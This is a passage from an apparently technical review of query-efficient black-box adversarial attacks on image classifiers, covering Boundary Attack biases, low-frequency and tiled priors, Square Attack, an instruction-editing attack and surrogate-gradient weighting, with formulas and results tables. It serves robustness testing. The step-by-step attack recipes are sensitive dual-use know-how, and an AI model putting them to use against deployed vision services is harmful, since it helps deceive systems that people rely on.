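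The formulas suggest a reason, though the success rates do not test it. The mask M contains the same fine detail as the remaining difference. Multiplying it by a smooth pattern gives a step that can fade the starting photograph across one region and strengthen it across another, at least where the difference keeps the same sign. The attack can then keep a dog's face while removing the lawn around it. Static gives neighbouring pixels unrelated changes, so no region fades as a whole. Perlin noise without the mask cannot reproduce the photograph's fine detail, so it cannot cancel that detail.

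Diehl and colleagues later reported that the same pair of biases had succeeded on 4% of images after 500 queries, 25% after 2,500, 46% after 5,000 and 72% after 10,000. The pair succeeded on more images in 5,000 queries than the blind attack did in 15,000. But a tester with only 500 queries per image would have gained very little from either bias.

The surrogate's effect is harder to interpret. At the full budget, it raised the combined success rate from 80% to 85%, which removed a quarter of the remaining failures. At 10,000 queries, it lowered the rate from 72% to 69%. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard error of such a difference over 1,000 images is about two percentage points, so the drop could be chance. Between 10,000 and 15,000 queries, the attack gained 8 points without the surrogate and 16 with it, a gap of more than five standard errors, which is too large to be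 chance.

The surrogate seems to have helped mainly near the end, which is surprising because its gradient should be most useful before the search has learned anything. The step-size rule may be part of the explanation. It wasted queries on oversized steps after about 10,000 queries, and recomputing the surrogate's gradient at each new image may have made some of those steps succeed. Whatever the cause, the surrogate was worth using for a tester with 15,000 queries but not for one with 10,000. This difference would not be visible in an ablation that reported only the final column.

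The same kind of surrogate helped more when it was used to construct the starting image. When Diehl and colleagues switched off the surrogate bias and used an Inception-ResNet only to choose which patches to paste into that image, the success rate at 15,000 queries rose from 80% to 90%, and to 96% after they retuned the settings. Their method also required photographs of the target class, as did the original attack.

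### Whether the biases interfere

Brunner and colleagues conclude that the biases "do not interfere with each other". The ablation supports this in a weak sense, since the attack with all three biases had the highest final success rate. It does not support a stronger reading that a tester could easily adopt, that each bias has the same effect whichever others are switched on and can therefore be chosen separately. Perlin noise and the mask strengthen each other, and the value of the surrogate depends on the budget.

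The departures are larger for individual images. Brunner and colleagues give the final ℓ2 distance for three photographs under all eight combinations. Smaller distances are better, and any distance below 25.89 counts as a success.

| Biases switched on | Snowplough to retriever | Goose to lipstick | Cello to black stork |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 27.10 | 42.36 | 47.36 |
| Surrogate | 21.73 | 40.51 | 57.74 |
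| Mask | 13.19 | 42.69 | 40.10 |
| Mask and surrogate | 12.40 | 41.69 | 41.84 |
| Perlin | 20.40 | 34.92 | 12.20 |
| Perlin and surrogate | 17.89 | 35.19 | 11.46 |
| Perlin and mask | 8.79 | 12.37 | 8.56 |
| All three | 8.28 | 10.54 | 5.90 |

Each bias can be assessed in 12 pairs of runs, four for each photograph, where the two runs differ only in whether they use that bias. Perlin noise shortened the distance in all 12 pairs. The mask lengthened it slightly in two, both on the goose. The surrogate lengthened it in three, with a large increase on the cello, from 47.36 to 57.74.

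On the same cello, the surrogate shortened the distance by 31% when Perlin noise and the mask were already in use. The surrogate had the same weaknesses in both cases, but the search had moved through different images and so used different gradients. The contrast was even sharper for the goose, where the mask did not help with static but cut the distance by almost two-thirds with Perlin noise.

Three illustrations can't show how often such losses occur, and some of the smaller differences may be luck, because every run draws different random patterns. But they do show that a success rate can leave out a lot. The surrogate moved a result across the threshold of 25.89 in only one of its 12 comparisons, turning the snowplough from a narrow failure into a success. The large loss on the cello would not appear in a success rate, because the attack failed both with and without the surrogate.

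Testers therefore learn more by comparing the full combination of biases with the same combination minus one, at the budget they actually have. Testing each bias alone would have made the mask look useless for the goose, where it turned out to matter most.

### Results against defended classifiers

Inception-v3 had no defence against adversarial examples. Brunner and colleagues also tried the attack on Google Cloud Vision API, a commercial image-recognition service, and report convincing results with a few hundred queries. Their best evidence on defended classifiers comes from the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where some teams submitted classifiers and others attacks.

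Under the rules Brendel and colleagues describe, an attack received only labels and could send at most 1,000 queries per image. The images were 64 by 64 pixels and came from 200 classes. The organisers ran each attack against the five strongest classifiers submitted so far and scored it by its median ℓ2 distance over all images and the five classifiers. If an attack failed on an image, they used the distance from that image to a plain grey picture.

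Brunner and Diehl first tested Perlin noise in about the simplest attack possible. The attack draws a random pattern, adds it to the original image at a fixed distance and queries the model with the result. Whenever the label changes, it reduces the distance by binary search and continues with new patterns. In the untargeted task, the median distance was 11.15 with Gaussian noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise, a 62% reduction. The Perlin noise entry placed in the top ten of the untargeted track, although they had intended it as a dummy.

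This is the cleanest evidence for the Perlin bias in the paper. The attack has no starting photograph, no mask and no rule for balancing two kinds of step, so none of these can account for the gain. The result also undermines the original reason for the bias. Brunner and Diehl had chosen smooth noise because denoisers would not remove it, but they learned from other participants that the winning classifiers did not use denoisers. Most used *adversarial training*, which means training on adversarial examples with the correct labels. Smooth noise worked anyway, so its advantage must have some other source.

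For the targeted task, they returned to the Boundary Attack.

| Boundary Attack, targeted, 1,000 queries | Median ℓ2 distance |
|---|---:|
| No bias | 20.2 |
| Perlin noise | 15.1 |
| Perlin noise and surrogate gradient | 9.5 |

They ran out of time to add the mask. The version with both biases came second in the targeted track, which had 63 participants.

These distances can't be compared directly with the ImageNet threshold of 25.89, because the images are smaller, with only 12,288 colour values. If the values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 9.5 is a typical change of 0.086 per value, compared with 0.05 at the ImageNet threshold, so the median attack in the challenge would still have failed by the ImageNet standard. The untargeted distance of 4.28 would have passed, at 0.039 per value, but an untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any of 199 wrong labels.

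In the challenge, Perlin noise shortened the median distance by 25%, and the surrogate shortened it by a further 37%. On the three ImageNet photographs above, adding the surrogate to Perlin noise changed the distance by −12%, +1% and −6%. Brunner and colleagues suggest that the better surrogates in the challenge may explain the difference. On ImageNet, they had used one model with ordinary training. In the challenge, they combined two of the organisers' published baseline networks, a ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Most of the classifiers under attack were also adversarially trained.

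Adversarial training changes which alterations a classifier is sensitive to. A surrogate trained in the same way is therefore more likely to share the tested classifier's remaining weaknesses, and its gradient is more likely to point the right way. Rony and Hafemann plotted an example in which the tested classifier was an adversarially trained DenseNet-161. They followed the gradients of two surrogates until the label changed, and the adversarially trained surrogate's gradient reached the boundary at a much smaller distance than the ordinary one's.

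Brunner and Diehl also set the bias weight to 0.5, the highest value they recommend, so every candidate lay within about 45 degrees of the surrogate's direction. A weight that high increases both the benefit of a good surrogate and the harm from a bad one.

The two experiments differ in other ways, so the surrogate may not account for the whole gap. The challenge's smaller query budget is a less likely cause than it seems, because it was slightly larger relative to the number of dimensions searched. The challenge allowed 1,000 queries for 12,288 dimensions, or about 8 per hundred dimensions, while the other experiment used 15,000 queries for 268,203 dimensions, or about 6 per hundred. Running the attack on the challenge's classifiers with an ordinarily trained surrogate, and changing nothing else, would separate the effect of the surrogate's quality from the other differences.

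The winning entry in the targeted track also supports this. Yaodong Yu and colleagues built several adversarial examples on their own surrogates, used queries to check which ones worked, and submitted the one closest to the original image, without running any search. They had trained the surrogates, a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-152, with the method that also won them the track for robust classifiers, so the surrogates were closely related to one of the strongest defences in the competition. With surrogates that good, a plain transfer attack beat the biased search.

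## Using knowledge of image structure: smoothness, blocks and subspaces

A tester without a surrogate model can still assume that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. If they do, changing neighbouring pixels in the same direction should have more effect than changing them independently. Perlin noise, the most useful single bias in the Boundary Attack, builds this assumption into the proposal distribution. Cosine waves and square blocks do too, and they make it easier to calculate how many dimensions the bias removes and which alterations it rules out.

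### Drawing only low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, built their noise with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses to write an image as a sum of waves. In a colour channel that is w pixels wide and w pixels high, the wave numbered (j, k) has the value

cos[π(a + ½)j/w] × cos[π(b + ½)k/w]

at row a and column b, counting from 0. The wave (0, 0) is a uniform tint, and larger values of j and k give finer ripples. The tester draws an alteration as follows.

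1. Choose a ratio r between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a Gaussian number for every wave whose j and k are both below rw, and set the numbers for all other waves to zero.
3. Scale each wave to length 1, multiply it by its number and add up the results. Do this separately for each colour channel.

With r = 1, the result is ordinary static, because the waves are another set of perpendicular axes for the same space. With r = 1/8 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the tester keeps 28 values of j and 28 of k, so the draw uses 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528, a 64-fold reduction. The finest remaining wave takes about eight pixels to go from light to dark.

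Guo and colleagues first tested the belief without running a search. They added random noise of a fixed size to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how often ResNet-50's prediction changed. Noise with r near 1/8 changed the prediction most often, and full-spectrum noise did so least often.

They then used the low-frequency noise in two attacks on ResNet-50. In the untargeted Boundary Attack, the median number of queries needed to reach an ℓ2 distance of 12.27 fell from 4,020 to 1,128. But the low-frequency version also fixes the size of the sideways step and queries the classifier once per round, while the ordinary attack queries it twice. Counted in rounds, the medians are about 2,010 and 1,128, so the gain is 1.8-fold instead of 3.6-fold.

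The targeted NES attack gives cleaner evidence because Guo and colleagues changed only the noise. They used r = 1/2, which keeps a quarter of the dimensions. The median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, again a factor of 1.8, and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%.

Low frequencies helped most against defences that remove fine detail. When images went through JPEG compression or were reduced to a coarser colour scale before reaching ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack with static made no progress. The low-frequency version reduced the average squared error to about 0.001 per colour value, level with the success threshold above, but took 30,000 queries. Brunner and Diehl had hoped Perlin noise would have this advantage.

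### Tiling the gradient

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues used blocks, which are simpler than waves. They divided the image into square tiles and estimated one gradient value per tile and colour channel. To make a query, the attack draws one random number per tile and copies it to every pixel in the tile. With tiles k pixels wide, the number of unknowns falls by a factor of about k². They used six-pixel tiles, so an Inception-v3 image of 299 by 299 pixels needs about 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 values instead of 268,203.

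They tested the belief on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For each one, they computed the true gradient, replaced every entry with the average over its tile, and measured the cosine between the averaged and original gradients. The cosine stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

This cosine shows whether tiling will save queries, and a prior can save them even if it misses most of the gradient. Averaging over tiles is an orthogonal projection, so the squared cosine equals the share s of the gradient's squared length that survives. By the earlier rule for subspaces, tiling helps if s > 1/k², or equivalently if the cosine exceeds 1/k, which is 0.17 for six-pixel tiles. For cosine waves, the same argument gives s > r², so r = 1/8 helps if the cosine between the gradient and its low-frequency part exceeds 0.125.

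Ilyas and colleagues added tiling to a version of their attack that already reused its previous gradient estimate. On Inception-v3, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, tiling reduced the failure rate from 11.6% to 4.6%. It also reduced the average number of queries from 1,214 to 703 on the images that plain NES could also attack successfully. Under an ℓ2 limit, tiling reduced the failure rate from 30.4% to 15.5%.

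The result for VGG16, an older convolutional network, was less favourable. Under the ℓ2 limit, the attack with both priors failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for plain NES. Ilyas and colleagues had kept the settings they tuned on Inception-v3. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, later found a bug in the code that selected the images. After fixing it, they measured a failure rate of 10.2% for the attack with priors but gave no corrected figure for NES, so it remains unclear whether the priors helped or hurt on VGG16.

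### Square Attack

Tiles have fixed positions, so they cannot line up with whatever the classifier responds to in a particular photograph. Andriushchenko and colleagues let the blocks fall anywhere and shrank them as the attack went on. Their method needs scores but doesn't estimate gradients. For an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it works as follows.

1. *Start with stripes.* Give every column of pixels a random change of +ε or −ε in each colour channel, constant from top to bottom.
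2. *Choose a square.* Take its side length from a fixed schedule and its position at random.
3. *Recolour it.* In each colour channel, pick +ε or −ε at random and set the whole square to the original image plus that change. Clip any colour value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. *Query.* Keep the new square if it narrows the gap between the score of the right class and the highest score of any other class. Otherwise, restore the previous image. Repeat from step 2.

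On a 224-pixel image with 10,000 queries, the first squares are 50 pixels wide. They shrink to 35 pixels after 10 queries, 18 after 200 and 3 after 8,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed this schedule by hand. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein replaced it with a learned one in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021).

Setting every perturbation value to +ε or −ε assumes that the loss keeps rising up to the edge of the allowed range. This is exactly true of a linear function, and Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful ℓ∞ attacks usually end up at that edge. The shrinking schedule, like the decreasing step size in gradient methods, assumes that large changes make progress early and small corrections do so later.

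The alterations are square because the first layer of a convolutional network slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. A filter can respond most strongly when the alteration covers its whole window. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete 3 by 3 windows, a 4 by 9 rectangle of the same area contains 14, and 36 scattered pixels usually contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square maximises this count. The proof covers only the first layer and applies less obviously to a vision transformer, which cuts the image into fixed patches.

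Using one sign for each colour channel relies on the same assumption as tiling, that the gradient is roughly constant over small areas. If the gradient is exactly constant over a square h pixels wide, with entries of size 1, a change with one sign has a dot product with it of size 2εh². Independent signs for each pixel mostly cancel, so the dot product is typically about 2εh in size. For a square 50 pixels wide, using one sign is therefore about 50 times as effective.

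Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices with untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Every version in the table succeeded on every image.

| Pixels changed | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Scattered | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
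| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random pixels | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the changed pixels into a square saved the most queries, even when the signs inside it were random. Using one sign per channel saved only 15% for scattered pixels but 52% within squares. This makes sense, because the belief about neighbouring pixels does not apply to scattered ones.

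The stripes mainly helped on easy images, reducing the median number of queries from 26 to 11 but the average by only a fifth. On VGG16, the median was a single query, so the starting pattern alone fooled the network on at least half the images. The ablation therefore mostly measures how good the first few dozen guesses are against an undefended classifier. The choices could rank differently in a targeted attack or against a robust classifier.

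The norm matters too, because under an ℓ2 limit, enlarging the alteration in one place leaves less for the rest of the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful ℓ2 alterations concentrate on a few areas, so the ℓ2 version of their attack moves its allowed change from one random window to another. Vertical stripes were no longer the best starting pattern under this limit, as they led to an average of 655 queries, compared with 616 for a grid of blocks.

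### Fast progress against a floor

Low-frequency noise and fixed tiles restrict the attack to a subspace, which can set a floor on the distance it reaches.

Guo and colleagues measured this floor by giving the Carlini and Wagner attack full access to ResNet-50's gradients but letting it change only the low-frequency waves. Since this attack does not need queries to find the gradient, its result depends mostly on which perturbations the subspace contains. The distances below are square roots of the study's average squared errors, converted to ℓ2.

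| Ratio r | Dimensions | Success rate | Typical ℓ2 distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100% | 2.05 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 3.23 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 4.92 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 4.85 |

At r = 1/8, the alterations are 58% larger than in the full space. At r = 1/32, the attack fails on almost half the images. The distance falls slightly in the last row, probably because the average includes only successful attacks, which leaves out the hardest images.

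Whether the floor matters depends on the success threshold. Testers who accept any distance below 12.27, as Guo and colleagues did in their Boundary Attack, will rarely notice a floor near 3, but those who want the smallest alteration that fools the classifier would overestimate its size by more than half.

In the Boundary Attack runs, by contrast, Guo and colleagues report that at higher values of r the error dropped quickly for about 2,500 rounds and then stalled, while at lower values it fell more slowly but ended up low. The stall must come from the search rather than from a floor set by the subspace. The subspace for r = 1/4 contains everything in the subspace for r = 1/8, so the wider search can reach anything the narrower one can. One possible cause is that useful directions become too rare near the end. A tester who sees an attack level off should therefore not assume that the subspace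 is too small.

A small calculation shows how the best size depends on the budget. Suppose a label-only attack is at a flat stretch of boundary. It sends B probes in random directions, each of length 1, from a subspace of m dimensions. The tester reverses the directions whose labels show a downward slope and averages them all. Each probe contributes about √(2/(πm)) along the part of the gradient inside the subspace, while the random remainder averages out to a squared length of about 1/B. If the subspace holds a share s of the gradient's squared length, then

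cosine² ≈ s / (1 + πm/(2B))

With m = 150,528, s = 1 and B = 100, this gives the cosine of 0.02 that Li and colleagues calculated in *QEBA* for blind sampling. A smaller m shrinks the denominator but also reduces s. The cosine cannot exceed √s, however many probes the tester sends.

The next table uses invented shares to show the effect.

| Ratio r | Dimensions | Assumed share s | Cosine, 100 labels | Cosine, 10,000 labels | Upper limit |
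|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 1/4 | 9,408 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 150,528 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 |

The smallest subspace is best with 100 labels per gradient estimate, and r = 1/8 is best with 10,000. With still more labels, larger subspaces would be best, so a ratio that works well in a short test may be a poor choice for a long one.

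Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, analyse the same trade-off for more general projections, including curved ones, and prove that a best dimension exists. They also show that an attack can improve by favouring directions close to the gradient when it samples within the subspace.

Since the tester does not know s in advance, Zhang and colleagues choose the dimension by trial. They start with a coarse subspace and run the attack for 1,000 queries on validation images. They then try finer subspaces until the average distance gets worse, and return to the previous size. They report that the best size was fairly stable across models and datasets, which suggests that a tester could run this trial on a controlled model and make fewer queries to the tested one. The rule could stop too early if the distance rises at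 one size but would fall again at a finer one. The limit of 1,000 queries also favours small subspaces if the real attack is much longer.

Square Attack avoids a hard floor in another way. New squares can partly overwrite older ones, leaving thin strips or single pixels, so in principle the attack can build almost any pattern of +ε and −ε. In practice, each square must improve the score, and for some gradients no first square does. If the gradient alternates like a chessboard, for instance, any square with an even side covers equal numbers of positive and negative entries, and their effects cancel. Andriushchenko and colleagues use such an example to explain why their convergence proof does not cover the final attack. The proof covers the version with independent signs, which needed about twice as many queries on average.

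### Which frequencies classifiers respond to

The evidence for a low-frequency bias comes mostly from attacks and supports a narrower claim than "classifiers are sensitive to low frequencies". The random-noise test on ResNet-50 is direct evidence, but only for that network. Guo and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, which found that low-frequency gradient attacks transferred much better to defended models, including the top defences from a 2017 competition. Restricting the attack to high frequencies did not give the same benefit, so having fewer dimensions does not fully explain the gain.

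Andriushchenko and colleagues found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to Square Attack's stripes, even though the stripes are not smooth. Their signs vary randomly from one column to the next, so a purely low-frequency search would never find them. The stripes are still highly structured, because with 224 columns and three colour channels, only 672 random signs determine the whole pattern. This fits a broader belief that networks respond to patterns that repeat over many pixels, whether or not those patterns are smooth.

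Perlin noise also worked against adversarially trained networks. But in Liu and colleagues' measurements, a robust WideResNet was more sensitive to the patterns that vary most in photographs only when those patterns were in brightness, not colour. A tester attacking a robust model could therefore restrict brightness changes to low frequencies and leave colour differences unrestricted.

The benefit of combining tiling with gradient reuse also varied by network. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the combination cut the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6% on Inception-v3 and from 10.4% to 3.4% on ResNet-50, but only from 10.5% to 8.4% on VGG16. Some of that difference may arise because the settings were tuned on Inception-v3. The dataset matters too, if only because image sizes differ. Andriushchenko and colleagues started with squares covering 5% of an ImageNet image but 30% of the much smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10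 images.

Even on Inception-v3, the gradient does not fit into a small subspace. Ilyas and colleagues expressed 5,000 gradients in terms of single pixels, wavelets (short localised waves) and principal components (the directions of greatest variation in a set of data). A small number of components did not hold most of the squared length in any of the three. An attack could still save many queries, but a tester should expect a limit to the saving.

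A low-frequency bias is therefore a reasonable first choice when the budget is far smaller than the number of colour values, the success threshold is loose, or a filter is likely to remove fine detail. Restricting the search entirely to low frequencies is a poor choice when the aim is to find the smallest successful alteration. The tester can check a particular case on a controlled model.

1. *Measure the share.* Take images from several stages of an attack, as well as the original photographs, and compute their gradients. Apply the cosine transform to each colour channel. Divide the sum of the squared low-frequency coefficients by the sum of all squared coefficients to get s, and compare it with r².
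2. *Compare with other subspaces.* Compute the same share for an equal number of high-frequency waves. If it is just as large, the belief about smoothness is wrong for this model, even if the low-frequency attack works.
3. *Measure the floor.* Run a white-box attack that can change only the chosen waves. Record its success rate and final distance, and compare them with those of an unrestricted attack.
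4. *Run the real attack.* Use the planned budget and success threshold, with and without the bias.
5. *Change the model.* Repeat the test on networks with different architectures and training, including a robust one if the tested classifier may have a defence.

If the share is large but the floor is too high, the tester can draw some candidates from the full space or widen the subspace later in the attack. If the share is close to r², the bias saves nothing and the tester should leave it out.

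### Generative priors

A fixed set of waves gives every image the same subspace, but a neural network can learn a more flexible set of alterations. In *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) used a trained network to turn a short random list of numbers into an alteration of the whole image. *Back in Black* (2021) lists three kinds of network that can do this: an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network (GAN). Li and colleagues report that linear projections and learned nonlinear projections each had advantages under different conditions.

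Zhang and colleagues also used a GAN, which they trained on gradients from other models. The generator therefore encodes information about classifiers as well as photographs, and the attack depends partly on a surrogate. *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes their method as building on *QEBA* and the nonlinear attack and adding a search for the right scale.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (September 2026) goes much further, with an attack that changes the visible content of a photograph. The Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA) searches over written editing instructions and requires the tested classifier's scores.

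1. A language model that can read images looks at the photograph and its label. It proposes one change to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to the object's material or colour, without naming or inserting another class.
2. A pretrained image editor carries out each instruction, and the attack queries the classifier with the results. The best edit is the one that brings a wrong class closest to beating the right one.
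3. The attack adds the other instructions to the best one in turn and keeps an addition only if it improves the score.
4. If no edit has changed the label, the language model sees which ones did well and badly, and proposes three more.
5. When an edit does change the label, the same language model checks that the picture looks plausible and still shows the original object. If it rejects the picture, the search continues.

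The test used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, eight classifiers and at most 100 queries per image. ASA succeeded on between 77.9% and 97.7% of images, depending on the classifier, and successful attacks took an average of 6 to 14 queries. On ResNet-50, its success rate was 94.1%, compared with 82.6% for the best competing query-based attack, though that attack used fewer queries when it succeeded. On a Swin transformer, the rates were 89.3% and 23.9%.

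Some of ASA's advantage in these figures must come from its freedom to make larger changes, so they do not show that the editing prior searches more efficiently for the same kind of alteration. The competing attacks mostly make small changes within a norm limit, while ASA may replace the whole background. On a similarity scale where 1 is closest to the original, images that ASA made against three of the classifiers scored 0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for the other query-based attacks. A fair control would use the same editor to make random edits, with the same budget of 100 queries. The paper comes close to this with an ablation that removes the structured guidance and the step that combines edits, and it reports a clear drop in success.

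The check for naturalness is also weak because the same language model proposes and evaluates the edits, and the only other evidence is automatic similarity and quality scores. Without human judges, a tester cannot tell how many successful images still clearly show the labelled object.

The paper also reports that instructions found for one image often work on others. The editor used instructions found with the Swin transformer to alter 21,500 new photographs from 430 classes. On average, 11 classifiers mislabeled 43.4% of the edited images, compared with 31.1% for instructions from the stripped-down attack. But an attack scored zero on any class for which it had found no instruction. The full attack found instructions more often, so it would have scored higher even if its instructions transferred no better. The paper does not mention excluding photographs that a classifier mislabeled before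 editing, so 43.4% may also overstate how often the edits caused the error.

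## Using a surrogate model's gradient, and how far to trust it

Low-frequency noise and tiles still leave the tester with thousands of directions to search. A surrogate model's gradient is a single direction, computed for the current image. How much it helps depends on its alignment α, the cosine between it and the tested classifier's true gradient. This alignment varies between images and during an attack, but Brunner and colleagues gave the surrogate a fixed weight. In 2019, Cheng, Dong and colleagues introduced *prior-guided random gradient-free* estimation (P-RGF), which measures α and uses it to set the weight.

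### Measuring the alignment and computing the weight

P-RGF requires scores. Each step of the attack works as follows.

1. *Get the surrogate's direction.* Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image and scale it to length 1. Call the result v.
2. *Measure the slope along v.* Query the tested classifier before and after a small step along v. The slope equals α times the length of the true gradient. If it is negative, reverse v.
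3. *Estimate the length of the true gradient.* Measure the slopes in ten random directions, average their squares, multiply by the number of dimensions d and take the square root. This works because the squared cosine between a random direction and the gradient averages 1/d. The length usually changes slowly, so the attack measures it only once every ten steps.
4. *Divide* the slope by the length to get α.
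5. *Compute the best weight* λ* from α, d and the number of draws q.
6. *Estimate the gradient.* If λ* is 1, use v itself and send no more queries. Otherwise, draw q directions biased towards v, measure the slope along each, multiply each direction by its slope and average the results.
7. *Move the image* along the estimate and pull it back if it has left the permitted distance.

Each biased direction is

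u = √λ v + √(1 − λ) r

where r is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to v. Every u therefore has length 1, and a share λ of its squared length lies along v. The best weight is

- λ* = 0, if α² ≤ 1/(d + 2q − 2)
- λ* = 1, if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2)
- λ* = (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²dq − α⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1), if α² lies between these limits.

Cheng and colleagues derived this by minimising the expected squared difference between the true gradient and the estimate, after scaling the estimate to whatever length fits best. They allowed the scaling because the attack uses only the estimate's direction.

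### What the three cases mean

A weight of 0 means that the surrogate's direction is no better than a random one, and usually worse. The draws then avoid v, since the tester has already measured the slope along v and found it close to zero. In practice this is blind sampling with one dimension removed. A weight of 1 means that the surrogate's direction is a better estimate than any average of q biased draws. Between these limits, λ* rises with α. It falls with q, because more queries give the tester more information that does not depend on the surrogate.

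For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 dimensions) and 50 draws, λ* is 0 if α is below 0.018 and 1 if α is above 0.177. The next table shows λ* for values of α between these two limits. Its last three columns give the cosine between the true gradient and three estimates: the surrogate alone, the P-RGF average, and the best combination of v with 50 blind measurements.

| α | λ* | Surrogate alone | P-RGF | Best combination |
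|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.127 | 0.128 |
| 0.05 | 0.0098 | 0.050 | 0.128 | 0.137 |
| 0.10 | 0.0145 | 0.100 | 0.137 | 0.162 |
| 0.15 | 0.0347 | 0.150 | 0.156 | 0.196 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.236 |

Even a weight of 0.0145 gives every draw a cosine of 0.12 with v, almost seven times the typical cosine of a blind draw. The random parts of the 50 draws point in different directions and mostly cancel in the average, while the part along v adds up because it is the same in every draw.

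The table also shows a weakness of adding the surrogate to every draw. Each measured slope combines the slopes along v and r, and the average multiplies this sum by the whole of u. The slope along v therefore also multiplies the random directions, which adds noise. At α = 0.15, 50 extra queries raise the cosine only from 0.150 to 0.156. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this problem by making an ordinary blind estimate first, then taking a weighted average of it and v. By their error formula, this would give a cosine of about 0.16 at α = 0.1, close to the best possible.

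### Why a very weak surrogate can beat 50 queries

For an Inception-v3 image with 268,203 dimensions and 50 draws, the lower limit is still about 0.002, but the upper limit falls to 0.019. A surrogate gradient that is 88.9 degrees from the true one, and so nearly perpendicular to it, therefore gets all the weight.

This happens because 50 blind queries recover only about 50/268,203 of the gradient's squared length, giving an estimate with a cosine of 0.014 to the true gradient. A surrogate gradient with a higher cosine is a better estimate on its own. If its cosine is between 0.014 and 0.019, biased draws still improve on it slightly.

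Following the surrogate also takes far fewer queries. A step with λ* = 1 uses about three: one at the current image, one along v, and on average one for the gradient's length. A blind step with 50 draws uses 51. By the squared-cosine rule, a surrogate with an alignment of 0.02 therefore guarantees about 36 times as much progress per query as blind sampling. The formula for λ* doesn't account for this difference, because it compares estimates made with the same number of draws. Using it can therefore add 50 queries for a small gain in accuracy when a tester with a tight query limit would do better to follow the surrogate.

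### What an error in α costs

Measuring the slope along v takes only one comparison, so most of the error in α comes from estimating the gradient's length. With ten random directions, the estimated length is typically off by about 22%. The estimate of α is between 0.74 and 1.59 times the true value in nine cases out of ten.

If the true α is 0.1 in the 3,072-dimensional example, the best weight gives a squared cosine of 0.0188. If the tester estimates α as 0.05, the squared cosine falls by 1%, to 0.0185. If the estimate is 0.15, it falls by 8%, to 0.0173. An estimate above 0.177 is worse, because the attack then follows the surrogate alone and the squared cosine drops to 0.010. This happens about once in 40 measurements, and the error can last for ten steps because the attack reuses the estimated length, though each of those steps still saves 50 queries.

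A large fixed weight is a more serious mistake. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the squared cosine is 0.0104, so the tester uses 50 queries to get an estimate little better than the surrogate's gradient alone.

The same weight can also mean different things in different papers. *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle* (2019) uses the guided search of Maheswaranathan and colleagues as a baseline with the same weight of 0.5, the value that performed best. But its covariance is 0.5 I + 0.5 UUᵀ, which omits the original formula's division by the number of dimensions. With one guiding direction and 3,072 dimensions, the original formula gives that direction about half of each draw's squared length. This version gives it about 0.065%, only twice its share in blind sampling.

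### What P-RGF gained

Cheng and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 10,000 queries and an ℓ2 limit of √(0.001d), or 16.4 for Inception-v3. The surrogate was ResNet-152. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries in successful attacks.

| Method | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No surrogate | 97.7%; 1,309 | 99.8%; 749 | 99.6%; 673 |
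| Fixed λ = 0.5 | 96.5%; 1,119 | 97.8%; 710 | 98.7%; 635 |
| Fixed λ = 0.05 | 97.8%; 1,021 | 99.7%; 624 | 99.3%; 511 |
| Computed λ* | 98.1%; 745 | 99.6%; 331 | 99.6%; 265 |
| Tiles, no surrogate | 99.1%; 910 | 100.0%; 372 | 99.7%; 429 |
| Tiles and computed λ* | 99.1%; 649 | 99.8%; 250 | 99.6%; 232 |

The classifiers are now old, but the comparison is still useful because the rows without tiles differ only in the weight. Computing λ* reduced the average number of queries by 43% on Inception-v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50, the network most like the surrogate. A fixed weight of 0.5 lowered the success rate on all three. A weight of 0.05 did better, but for an Inception-v3 image it is the best choice only if α is about 0.017.

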